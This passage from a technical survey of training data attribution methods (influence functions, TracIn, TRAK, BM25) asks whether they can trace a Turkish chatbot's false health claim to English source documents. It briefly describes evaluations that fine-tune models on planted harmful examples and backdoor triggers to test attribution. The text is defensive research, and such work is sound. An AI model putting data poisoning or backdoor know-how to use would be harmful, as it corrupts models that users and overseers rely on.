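The shortcuts make the scores somewhat less accurate. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared several approximations and found that more accurate curvature matrices gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by Gauss-Newton with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The gaps widened in deeper networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids inverting a matrix by sampling many slightly different versions of the trained model.

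Still, a rough curvature estimate seems to be much better than none. Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC scores with the PBRF for an 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both beat the plain dot product. EK-FAC's top sequences shared words with the query, while the dot product's had no noticeable relationship to it. The test checked scores against the PBRF and used English queries, so it doesn't show how well EK-FAC predicts retraining or works across languages.

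A change of language affects both gradients in the formula and the curvature. When the query is in Turkish and the document is in English, the gradients come from predicting tokens in different languages, so they can overlap only through parameters that both languages use. The curvature depends on the languages in the text used to estimate it. Estimating it from an English sample would probably give values that are too low in the Turkish directions, and dividing by them would inflate the scores of Turkish documents regardless of their content.

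Grosse and colleagues also applied EK-FAC only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a model's parameters. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens. Leaving out attention could hide some influence, but leaving out the embeddings probably matters little here, since *tarçın* and *cinnamon* have separate ones.

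### TracIn adds up the effects of training steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called TracIn. It starts from an idealized experiment that credits a document with the drop in the query's loss each time the model trains on that document. The credits of all documents add up to the total drop in the query's loss over training.

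The observer would need to know the query in advance, and nobody was asking about cinnamon when the developer trained the chatbot. TracIn therefore estimates the drops afterward. When a model takes a small training step on a document, the query's loss falls by roughly the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn calculates this at saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

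TracIn = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × g_query · g_document)

The formula assumes that the model sees each document once between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues derived it for plain gradient descent, but they expect it to keep the same form for other training algorithms, such as Adam, which is often used to train language models. For a small digit classifier, the estimated change in loss at individual steps correlated with the actual change at 0.978.

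TracIn handles repeated information better than a strict counterfactual does. Deleting any one of the forty supplement pages may change nothing, but TracIn can still give each page credit for the times the model trained on it. But a page keeps that credit even if later training erased what the model learned from it.

TracIn also ignores curvature, so at each checkpoint it has the same weakness as the dot product in the example. Using several checkpoints may help or hurt with a Turkish query. If an early checkpoint was saved before the model developed representations shared by English and Turkish, the English pages will overlap little with the query at that checkpoint. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. TracIn is then a dot product multiplied by a constant.

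### Normalizing gradients removes one bias and keeps another

A few unusual documents have very large gradients and can dominate the rankings for many unrelated queries. A document's language can cause this. In *How do languages influence each other?*, Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023) studied which languages a multilingual model relied on. In early trials with an influence method that did not normalize gradients, languages such as Korean ranked highest suspiciously often. This may be because the model predicted Korean poorly, since poorly predicted text tends to produce large gradients.

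Choenni and colleagues therefore combined TracIn with cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients:

cosine = (g_query · g_document) / (length of g_query × length of g_document)

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two gradients and ignores their sizes, so a document that barely changed the model can score as high as one that changed it a lot.

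In the invented example, normalization makes the result slightly worse. The English source scores 1/(√2 × √5) = 0.32 and the timetable scores 2/(√2 × 2) = 0.71. The source page's English component makes its gradient longer but adds nothing to its overlap with a Turkish query, so the page scores lower for being in English. Cosine similarity can stop Korean documents from dominating every list, but it can't make English and Turkish gradients more alike.

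### TRAK replaces the model with a simpler one

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, started from logistic regression, where statisticians already have a fast and accurate formula for the effect of deleting an example. TRAK treats a neural network as if it were a logistic regression, in five steps:

1. It assumes that the model's output changes in proportion to its parameters, so that an example's gradient can serve as the input to the simpler model. The output here is the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1−p)), where p is its probability. (Using log-odds throughout a gradient method can greatly improve its results, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*.)
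2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, φ.
3. It scores each document as φ_queryᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_document × (1 − p_document). Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and p_document is the probability that the model gives to the document's correct answer.
4. It repeats this for several models trained on random subsets of the data and averages the results.
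5. It shrinks all the scores toward zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of H in the influence function. The factor 1 − p_document reduces the score of any example that the model already predicts confidently. Park and colleagues also derive nearly the same formula from influence functions that use the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because of random choices during training, and no document explains that difference. TRAK averages over several models to account for this randomness, which the other formulas leave out. On image classifiers and a small English language model, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as earlier methods that needed over 100 times as much computation. An investigator with one large chatbot can't train several more, though Park and colleagues suggest using several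 checkpoints of the same model instead.

TRAK ignores any effect that its linear approximation doesn't capture. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that if the gradients are shortened to too few dimensions, TRAK may also fail to separate influential examples from unrelated ones. A Turkish query changes TRAK's inputs much as it changes an influence function's. The query's gradient overlaps less with that of its English source, and the languages in the training data determine ΦᵀΦ. If that overlap is small, it may be among the first things lost when the gradients are shortened.

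### Representation similarity ignores how the model learned

Some methods don't use gradients at all. Representation similarity runs the query and the document through an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and compares the lists:

score = Enc(query) · Enc(document)

The encoder can be the chatbot itself, often using its last-layer activations at the last token, or a separate model built for text search. This takes far less compute than calculating gradients, but the formula doesn't account for whether the model trained on the document. A page published after training could get a high score, and so could the Turkish hospital page that quotes the cinnamon claim to refute it.

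*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a Qwen model with 500 million parameters and four fine-tuning datasets. Similarity between last-layer representations had an average LDS of 3.9, where 100 is perfect. A general-purpose text encoder averaged 7.7, and an influence function with compressed gradients reached 18.5.

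Sun and colleagues then trained an encoder for attribution. They fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 subsets of data, recorded how well each resulting model predicted various test examples, and trained the encoder to rank the subsets by those results. It averaged 26.2, so representations can be useful if their training reflects cause as well as resemblance. But if the training runs rarely involve learning something in one language and using it in another, the encoder has little opportunity to learn to recognize influence across languages.

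With an ordinary encoder, the effect of changing language depends on the layer. The last layer is a common choice, but probably a poor one for comparing a Turkish query with an English document, because it is so language-specific. The middle layers should bring the supplement pages closer to the query, but they should do the same for any other English page that discusses cinnamon and insulin, regardless of what it says about them.

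### BM25 loses almost all its evidence

BM25 looks only at words. The version that Grosse and colleagues used adds up a weight for each query token that also appears in the document:

weight = log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

C is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the token, so rare tokens count for more. Standard versions of BM25 also factor in how often the token appears in the document and how long the document is. BM25 doesn't use the model or account for synonyms, word order or meaning.

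Word matching can connect documents in different languages only through names, numbers and loanwords with the same spelling. *Vitamin* is the same word in Turkish and English, as is the brand name of a drug. But *insülin* doesn't match *insulin* unless the software removes accents, and *diyabet* doesn't match *diabetes*.

BM25's word weights can make this worse. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, only 1,000 of them in Turkish, and the everyday Turkish word *için* ("for") appears in 800 of them. BM25 treats *için* as rare and gives it a weight of 7.1, while *vitamin*, which appears in 5,000 documents, gets 5.3. A bus timetable containing *için* would then outrank an English supplement page whose only match is *vitamin*.

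Researchers often use BM25, a simple word-matching method, as a baseline that more complicated methods should beat. It is hard to beat when all the text is in English, where it was better than Chang and colleagues' gradient method at finding passages that state a given fact. But a Turkish query shares so few words with English sources that a method could easily beat BM25 and still miss most of the true sources.

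## Do the scores find source documents written in another language?

In the few small tests that exist, the scores find source documents in another language to some extent. They can link a training example to its translations, and in large models, English documents have some estimated influence on Korean and Turkish outputs. But as of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted a known source in one language and measured how highly a method ranks it for a query in another. An investigator in the Ankara case would need that result to judge whether the forty English pages would rank near the top.

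### A classifier's top-ranked examples came from several languages

The most detailed evidence comes from Choenni and colleagues, who fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on three text classification tasks. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), whether two sentences are paraphrases (PAWS-X), and whether an Amazon review is positive or negative (MARC). For each task, they trained the model on 2,000 examples in each of five languages, then selected 25 test items per language that it had classified correctly. For each item, they scored all 10,000 training examples with TracIn and examined the 100 with the highest scores.

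For most test languages, many of the top-scoring training examples were in the other four languages. On PAWS-X, more than half of the top 100 for every language except Korean came from other languages, even after the researchers doubled the amount of training data in the test language. In a later analysis of the reviews, with 500 test items per language, German examples made up 33% of the top 100 for German items, and English examples made up 17%.

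These shares are less impressive than they seem, because four fifths of the training data were in other languages and a random ranking would fill about 80 of the top 100 places with them. The German share was 33%, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so TracIn favored German examples, though not overwhelmingly.

The translations are better evidence, because when an example scored highly in one language, its translations often did too. Each XNLI and PAWS-X example existed in all five languages. Choenni and colleagues counted how many of the top-ranked examples from other languages were translations of top-ranked examples in the test language. The share was 58% to 62% for XNLI. For PAWS-X, it was 43% to 46% for the European languages and 31% for Korean. If the examples from other languages had been chosen at random, the share would have been at most 5%, because no more than 100 of the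 test language's 2,000 examples can be top-ranked.

In one German XNLI item, one speaker isn't sure why something is so and the other is sure of the reason. Its second-highest match was an English pair, "yeah i don't know why" and "I know why", and its third was the Russian translation of that pair. The three pairs have a similar pattern of meaning but share few or no words.

Korean was more isolated, supplying about 13% of the top examples for the other PAWS-X languages. Only about 11% of those Korean examples were entirely in the Korean alphabet, or one or two in a typical top 100. The rest included words in other scripts, often names like *Juan*, and Choenni and colleagues suggest that these words may have linked the examples to the other languages. It's hard to be sure without knowing how many of all 2,000 Korean training examples contained such words.

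The cinnamon case differs from these tests because the Ankara chatbot had no Turkish page to learn the claim from. In the tests, the model could learn each task from examples in the test language, and for two of the tasks it saw the same examples in every language.

### Retraining confirmed that the top examples mattered as a group

Choenni and colleagues also checked their rankings by retraining the model without the 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 highest-scoring examples for a test item. The model's confidence in the correct answer fell as they removed more examples, but the drop began to level off after about 100, so they analyzed the top 100.

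This is a counterfactual test, which most attribution studies of large models lack. But each removed group mixed examples in the test language with examples in other languages. The drop in confidence could have come mostly from losing the examples in the test language, so the test doesn't show that the foreign-language examples had any effect. Removing only the foreign-language examples, and comparing the result with removing the same number of examples at random, would have tested that.

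The researchers also note that the top-ranked examples often had the same label as the test item, such as "paraphrase", so removing many of them leaves the model with fewer examples of that label. This could lower the model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the examples' content.

### The ranking changed when the test language was missing from training

In one of their experiments, the test language had no training examples at all, which is closer to the Ankara case. Choenni and colleagues retrained the PAWS-X model without Korean, and then again without Spanish. The models still classified 74% of Korean items and 81% of Spanish items correctly, so they must have learned the task from other languages. (They had also seen Korean and Spanish text in pretraining.)

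After Korean was removed from the training data, only 5% of the new top-ranked examples were English or French translations of the Korean examples that had ranked highest before. For Spanish, the figure was 14%. Of the examples in the remaining languages that had been in the top 100 before the removal, 4% were there again, compared with 13% in the Spanish experiment.

A random ranking could produce a translation share of up to 5%, depending on how many Korean examples were in the original list, so the Korean result may be little better than chance. The Spanish result is clearly above chance.

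There are at least two explanations. The model may have solved the task differently when it had no examples in the test language, in which case the new ranking could be accurate. Or TracIn's rankings may change a lot whenever a model is retrained, even on the same data. Training a second model on all five languages with a different random seed would have helped distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers report no such comparison.

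An investigator should be careful about generalizing from one model to another. Suppose she traced the cinnamon claim in a model that had learned it from Turkish pages, and found certain English pages that also scored highly. In a model trained without the Turkish pages, quite different English pages might score highest.

### The language mix depends on which parameters are included

A gradient score adds up contributions from many parameters, and leaving some out changes which languages rank highest. Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) studied this in *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, using the same three tasks. For each language, they switched off the attention heads that mattered least to the model's performance in that language, a tenth at a time, until performance fell to 95% of its original level. They then recalculated the TracIn scores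 using only the language's subnetwork, which consisted of the remaining heads.

In most cases, using the test language's subnetwork raised that language's share of the top examples by 1 to 8 percentage points. But for German reviews, the German subnetwork raised the German share only from 33% to 35%, while the English share rose from 17% to 24%. A subnetwork chosen for one language can thus also bring in more examples from a related language.

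As a control, the researchers scored German paraphrase items with randomly chosen subnetworks, and the German share never rose. This suggests that the original subnetworks reflected something about how the model handles each language. In another experiment, they let each language's training examples update only that language's subnetwork. This sometimes made the model draw more on other languages, even though it seems like a good way to keep languages apart.

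These results suggest that scoring only the parameters that languages share might improve cross-language searches. Grosse and colleagues saw something similar with English queries to their largest model. When they calculated influence from only the lowest or highest third of the layers, the top sequences clearly shared words with the output, while the middle third tended to produce sequences with related ideas. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the top middle-layer sequence discussed several economic indicators but never mentioned the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer.

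The middle layers therefore seem like the natural place to look for the English source of a Turkish answer, but this is still a guess, because Grosse and colleagues reported these comparisons only for English queries.

### English documents had more influence on translated queries in larger models

Grosse and colleagues ran their own cross-language experiment on text generation, using much larger models. They tested two queries: the conversation about shutting down an AI assistant and a simple factual sentence about water. For each query and each of four models, they selected the ten most influential English sequences, then measured how much those sequences influenced the query's Korean and Turkish translations. For both queries, the influence on the translations was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

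The smallest model's result isn't surprising, given its top-ranked sequences. For a math problem about selling clips, one of them was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable. That match depends on the word *clips* and would be lost in translation. For the same problem, one of the largest model's top sequences was a calculation of the average number of friends in a group, and that connection could remain in a Turkish translation. Larger models may show more influence across languages because their top English sequences are related to the query by meaning.

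The experiment is encouraging for the Ankara case because it includes Turkish and a conversation with an assistant. But it started from documents that the researchers had already found using the English query. An investigator with only a Turkish answer would have to find the source documents among all the training documents. She could translate the answer into English and trace the translation, but this would show which documents influence the English text, which the model might never have produced.

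The researchers also didn't report where the ten sequences would rank in a full search with the Turkish query. A sequence can keep much of its influence and still rank far down if many Turkish documents score higher. Nor did they report scores for randomly chosen English sequences, which would have shown how much of the influence was specific to these ten. With two queries and no retraining, the experiment gives a reason to expect some signal across languages in large models, but doesn't show how often a search would succeed.

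### A 2026 test measured how well scores match translations

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test. The researchers translated 50 English math problems and 40 English medical questions into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. For each English item, each method ranked all the translations from the same subject, 200 for math and 160 for medicine. Accuracy was the share of the top four that were translations of that item.

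The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. DataInf and HyperINF are influence functions that approximate the curvature differently, and LESS compares compressed gradients. The ranges below show the lowest and highest accuracy across the models.

| Method | Medical questions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 2.5% | 2% |
| Representation similarity | 13% to 48% | 9% to 37% |
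| DataInf | 14% to 42% | 7% to 18% |
| LESS | 19% to 47% | 14% to 36% |
| HyperINF | 36% to 69% | 37% to 65% |
| Ren and colleagues' new score | 53% to 63% | 60% to 93% |

Every method did better than chance, but their results differed widely, even between two methods that approximate the same formula. Good results in one language didn't guarantee good results across languages. A separate benchmark tested whether the methods could find math problems that used the same arithmetic operation. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DataInf found 88% of the relevant examples on that benchmark but 7% on the translated math problems. The two tasks differ in more than language, so language may not explain the whole drop.

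Ren and colleagues' score doesn't require a gradient for each document. One part is high when two texts call for the same output tokens in similar contexts. A second part can also connect different tokens if the model's output layer represents them similarly, so it might link *cinnamon* with *tarçın*. Adding the second part raised the smallest model's accuracy from 49% to 63% on the medical questions and from 44.5% to 60% on the math problems. HyperINF did better on the medical questions, with 69%, although the researchers describe the combined score as markedly better than the gradient methods for this model.

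The test is easier than the Ankara search. There were at most 200 candidates, and an exact translation of the query was always among them. Math problems also tend to keep the same numbers in every language, which may have helped some methods. Most importantly, none of the candidates were in English, so no unrelated document in the query's own language could outrank the translation, as the bus timetable outranked the supplement page in the invented example.

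The researchers also didn't check whether training on a translation changed the model's answer to the English item. They defined the translations as the correct documents for a score to find. The test therefore measures whether a score can recognize the same content in another language, which is necessary for tracing but doesn't show that a document caused the model's answer.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) used attribution in a multilingual model to find the parameters that make the model copy words it should translate, but it did not rank source documents. Doubling the strength of those parameters in the first three layers nearly tripled copying in the final model, so the method had found parameters that affect copying. In *One Model, Many Morals*, verbatim matches were more often highly relevant for English answers than for answers in other languages, but this is weak evidence of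 what caused the answers.

### The missing experiment

None of the three main tests combines the features that the Ankara investigator would need:

| Test | Did the researchers know the true source? | Could documents in the query's language compete? | Did retraining confirm an effect across languages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choenni and colleagues | No | Yes | No, they removed all languages together |
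| Grosse and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | No, they used translations instead | No | No |

A decisive test would plant invented facts in the training data, each in a single source language, and then trace the model's answers in many languages. Most of what this test needs already exists. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, wrote 2,048 invented facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". They trained bilingual models from scratch and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, with 768 of the facts appearing in only one of the two. They measured how well the models learned the facts but didn't calculate attribution scores.

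They found that in an English-Arabic model with 360 million parameters, seeing a fact in one language helped the model answer in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the question's language. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found that only a small fraction of a model's English knowledge carried over to Persian. If an English document had no effect on the Arabic answer, a method that ranks it low is right. The test needs retraining because researchers could otherwise mistake this low ranking for a failure of attribution.

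Working only in English, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model with the relevant documents and another without them, then looked for questions that only the first model answered correctly (*Under the Influence*). In a cross-language test, researchers would apply this check separately to each query language. To avoid training a new model for every fact, they could train, say, ten models, each without the documents for a random half of the facts, and compare the models trained on each fact's documents with those that weren't.

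If a planted claim contains a made-up name like *Cultramive*, the name would probably look the same in English and Turkish, so BM25 could find the source by matching that one word. Some of the planted claims should connect ordinary words, as the cinnamon claim does. The claims should also vary in the type of fact they contain. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which trained tiny models on invented languages, one model answered perfectly across languages when the answer was a year but not when it was a city.

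The candidates should vary in format and include documents in the query's language that discuss the same subject without making the claim, like the Turkish hospital page. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, put the same English questions into different answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. Gradients of fine-tuning examples were similar when two datasets shared a format, even if the tasks differed. When the questions were the same but the type of format differed, the similarity was close to zero. A Turkish chat reply and an English sales page differ in both language and format, so a test needs to vary the two separately to distinguish their effects.

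Researchers would then calculate Recall@N, the share of a query's N true source documents that rank in the top N, separately for each pair of source and query languages. An average over all pairs could hide a failure to find sources in other languages, since a method might find nearly every source in the query's language and none in any other. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of multilingual search, avoids this with a measure that counts only relevant documents in languages other than the query's.

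The obvious baselines are a multilingual text encoder and BM25 with a machine-translated query. If these found as many sources as the gradient methods, an investigator could skip the gradients, at least for finding documents that state the claim. The test should also cover several kinds of attribution method, because a result for TracIn may not hold for the others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve methods and found that different kinds agreed only partly about which documents mattered.

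The compute required is probably one reason nobody has done this. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking attribution by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Small models take less compute to retrain, but they may transfer so little between languages that there is hardly anything to trace.

One solution is to plant the facts in a larger model that is already trained, so that each retrained copy would need only the extra training. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) did this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, but did not test attribution across languages. The results would apply most directly to documents that a model sees late in training, but the supplement pages could have come at any point.

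Gaber and colleagues' work also suggests a way to test attribution methods on small models. They made two artificial languages by giving a model two copies of English with separate tokens. When the tokens were completely separate, facts did not transfer between the copies. When matching tokens shared 20% of their embeddings, seeing a fact in the other copy was worth 8.6% as much as seeing it in the same copy, and at 50% sharing it was worth 82.7%. Researchers could set the amount of transfer in advance and check whether attribution scores for documents in the other copy rise with it. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice for the Ankara case, though passing it wouldn't show how well the method handles Turkish.

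## How reliable are the scores when the true source is known?

In English, researchers have taught models something new from documents they chose, then checked whether attribution methods find those documents. This kind of experiment is still missing across languages. The English results are uneven. In one 2026 benchmark, most methods missed most of the sources when many documents stated the same fact. A small change to the scoring recovered nearly all of them on one task but helped much less on another.

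### Three ways to test a score

The most direct test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which retrains models on random subsets of the data and compares their outputs with predictions made by summing the scores of each subset's documents. This tests the counterfactual claim itself, but it can require hundreds of retrained models, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It would also work poorly for the Ankara case. If each subset contained a random half of the corpus, it would usually include between 14 and 26 of the forty supplement pages. No subset would have close to zero, so the chatbot might repeat the cinnamon claim after every retraining. Most of the differences between the retrained models would then come from other documents or from the randomness of training.

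Planting facts takes fewer resources. Researchers write documents about something that doesn't exist, train the model on them, and calculate Recall@N. For the supplement pages, N would be 40, and if ten of the pages ranked in the top forty, Recall@40 would be 0.25. Only documents that state the fact count as correct, so a method that ranked the bilingual recipes highly would lose points even if the model's output depended on them. Researchers also usually plant facts during fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to documents from early in pretraining.

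The third option is to use the scores for a practical task, such as finding toxic examples in a training set. This measures whether a method is useful, but a method can succeed without measuring which examples caused the model's behavior. If all the toxic examples look alike, any method that recognizes toxic text will find them.

### In 2024, influence functions did badly on practical tasks

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran three tests on 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral assistants. In one test, they fine-tuned the assistants on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was also harmful.

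On Llama-2, the gradient methods identified the true source 92.5% to 95% of the time when half the training examples were harmful, but only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time when 8% were. For an answer about insider trading, one method ranked an example about recycling paper first, and two others ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity, which uses no gradients, was right 97.7% of the time.

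The other two tests gave similar results. One checked whether the top example belonged to the same category as the query, such as the same emotion. The other used planted backdoors and checked for examples with the same trigger. Gradient methods did well with one trigger, but much worse with three or five. They also did well on arithmetic problems.

Li and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failures:

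- With a large model and a little damping, the inverse curvature matrix is almost the same in every direction, so dividing by it barely changes the ranking. This would explain why methods with and without curvature scored about the same.
- The formula assumes that training has converged, and it's hard to tell when fine-tuning has.
- Parameter changes may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful examples made it comply with harmful requests.

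The last argument is weaker than it looks because influence functions depend on the direction of a parameter change, and two changes of the same size can affect an answer very differently.

The study also tested only some of the available methods. It included LiSSA, DataInf and a plain gradient comparison, but not EK-FAC or TRAK. And it counted a document as correct if it belonged to the right category, which favors methods that measure resemblance.

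### More documents per fact made the sources harder to find

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues released a more controlled test, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts and changed one property of the training data at a time.

The main task teaches the model 50 made-up functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. Both the function names and the values are new tokens, so the model can't have learned anything about them in pretraining. An AI model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated tests. Every query contains the phrase "the output of", as in "The output of f(67) is", but none of the documents do, so a method can't find the source just by matching the query's wording.

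Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50. In some versions they also added one distractor for each document, a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right value but is about a different function. These are the Recall@N results, where a random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
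|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, less compressed gradients | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Plain dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

TRAK's collapse is partly due to its settings. It usually compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000, it still found half of the sources at 50 documents per fact.

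Yu and colleagues also kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50. Some of the decline could come from this drop in repetition rather than from the number of documents. In pretraining, the model doesn't see a page fewer times when other pages repeat its claim, so the decline may be smaller there.

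Representation similarity clearly performed best in 2024 but did badly in CATT, probably because the task was different. In the 2024 task, harmful answers had a lot in common with one another and little with harmless text such as advice on recycling. In CATT, all the documents are about functions that return a value, and the method has to find the ones about a particular function. When distractors were included, it ranked every distractor for a query above every true source.

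These results suggest a problem for multilingual searches, although this is an inference, since CATT's natural-language text is in English. If a false claim has been translated, a corpus may contain the same page in English, German, Spanish and Arabic, much as CATT contains many differently worded documents that teach one fact. A method that misses more sources as English documents accumulate might also miss more as translations accumulate. Its performance could decline less if the model learns each language's version partly separately, or more if the query's gradient overlaps only weakly with each translation.

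### The important words get lost in the average

A document's score is an average over its tokens, and only a few of those tokens state the fact. In a CATT document of about 240 tokens, these might be the tokens that give the function's value. The other tokens outweigh them in the average, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

The standard loss makes this worse. Its gradient is a scaled-down version of the log-odds gradient that TRAK starts from. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then, leaving out the sign:

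standard gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

If the model predicts a function's value with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01. If it predicts an ordinary word elsewhere in the document with 60% confidence, the factor is 0.4, so that word gets 40 times as much weight. The words that state a fact therefore count less toward the score as the model learns the fact better.

To repair the score, Yu and colleagues used the log-odds gradient, which removes this factor, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested both changes on the plain dot product, with 50 documents per function and distractors. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score, 0.30 with the top-ten average alone, 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods and all the tasks, using both changes added 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

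The same factor explains why TRAK failed when distractors were present. TRAK multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the model's average confidence in the document's tokens. The model had nearly memorized the true sources, so their factor was below 0.01. The distractors contained random numbers that the model couldn't predict, so their factor was almost 0.2, and TRAK gave them about 20 times as much weight as the true sources.

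Document length also mattered. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, so averaging over tokens favors it over a long document with the same total score. Summing the log-odds scores, without averaging them or selecting tokens, was enough to raise the dot product's recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85. In a multilingual corpus, length could add another bias, because tokenizers often split the same content into more tokens in Turkish than in English.

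The repair helped less on CATT's other task, in which the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch and any other suitcase goes to Cedar. The query describes a "valise", a word that appears in none of the documents, with a new combination of properties. Average recall for EK-FAC, the best gradient method, rose from 0.19 to only 0.55. The cinnamon claim may be more like these rules than like the functions, because it is expressed in ordinary words and has no unique name. Unlike the answers in CATT, which are all single tokens, the claim is many tokens long.

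On the function task without distractors, CATT raised the plain dot product's average recall from 0.07 to 1.00 without using curvature. The information was in the gradients, but the usual way of combining them hid it. This suggests a possible explanation for the 2024 result, but Yu and colleagues didn't rerun the 2024 tasks, so we don't know whether CATT would have worked on them. An investigator would also have to choose how many tokens to keep, without known sources to tune the number on.

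### The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that matter

Yu and colleagues also tried the repair on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, which has about 1.6 million training examples and labels showing which ones state each fact. They chose 50 facts that a small model had learned, removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and measured how many of the 50 it got wrong. The log-odds gradient increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC, and from 7 to 22 for the dot product. Selecting the top tokens made little further difference.

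Removing every example labeled as stating one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25 found 76% of the labeled examples, and removing the examples it selected lowered accuracy by 15 points. BM25 did much better than EK-FAC on Recall@N, but EK-FAC did better in the retraining test.

The gradient methods' top examples included some that taught the model what kind of answer a question needs. Removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind, by 8 to 15 points with the log-odds scores. For the Ankara chatbot, the English page that recommends a herb instead of blood pressure pills could be such an example. It never mentions cinnamon, but it may help teach the model that a plant can replace a prescription.

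Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, so their November 2026 experiment is closer to the Ankara case than CATT is. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one model with the relevant sentences and one without. They tested the models on four points of grammar and on facts such as the capital of Poland.

The share of relevant sentences in the top ten varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", it reached 86%. For reflexives such as "himself", it was at most 30%, while BM25 scored 100% by matching the word. For facts, a sentence counted as relevant if it named both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and the share was at most 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, and a gradient comparison without curvature was the weakest.

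For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each fact contained only one of the fact's two names, and 19% contained both. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers suspect that normalizing the gradients gave very short sentences too much weight. But ranking a sentence with one name highly isn't necessarily a mistake, since models sometimes guess from names, as in the Addis Ababa example.

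It was hard to isolate facts that depended on their supporting sentences. Removing those sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 points, and the model answered just 261 facts correctly with the sentences and incorrectly without them. If a simple fact is this hard to trace to its source in one language, a low score for an English document on a Turkish query could have many explanations besides the language.

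### Subtracting a contrasting answer might help across languages

For most of their results, Sindlinger and colleagues calculate a sentence's influence on the correct statement, such as "Paris is in France", and subtract its influence on a wrong one, such as "Paris is in Germany". This contrast should mostly cancel out whatever the two statements share. For facts, it gave roughly the same ranking as the correct statement alone, but for reflexives it was essential.

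It might do more for a Turkish query, because both statements would be in Turkish. In the three-direction example, the query's gradient is (1,0,1), where the components are shared meaning, English and Turkish. Suppose that a Turkish reply telling the mother to continue the injections has the gradient (0,0,1). Subtracting it from the query's gradient leaves (1,0,0). The English source, (1,2,0), then scores 1 and the unrelated Turkish document, (0,0,2), scores 0, so the source ranks first without any correction for curvature.

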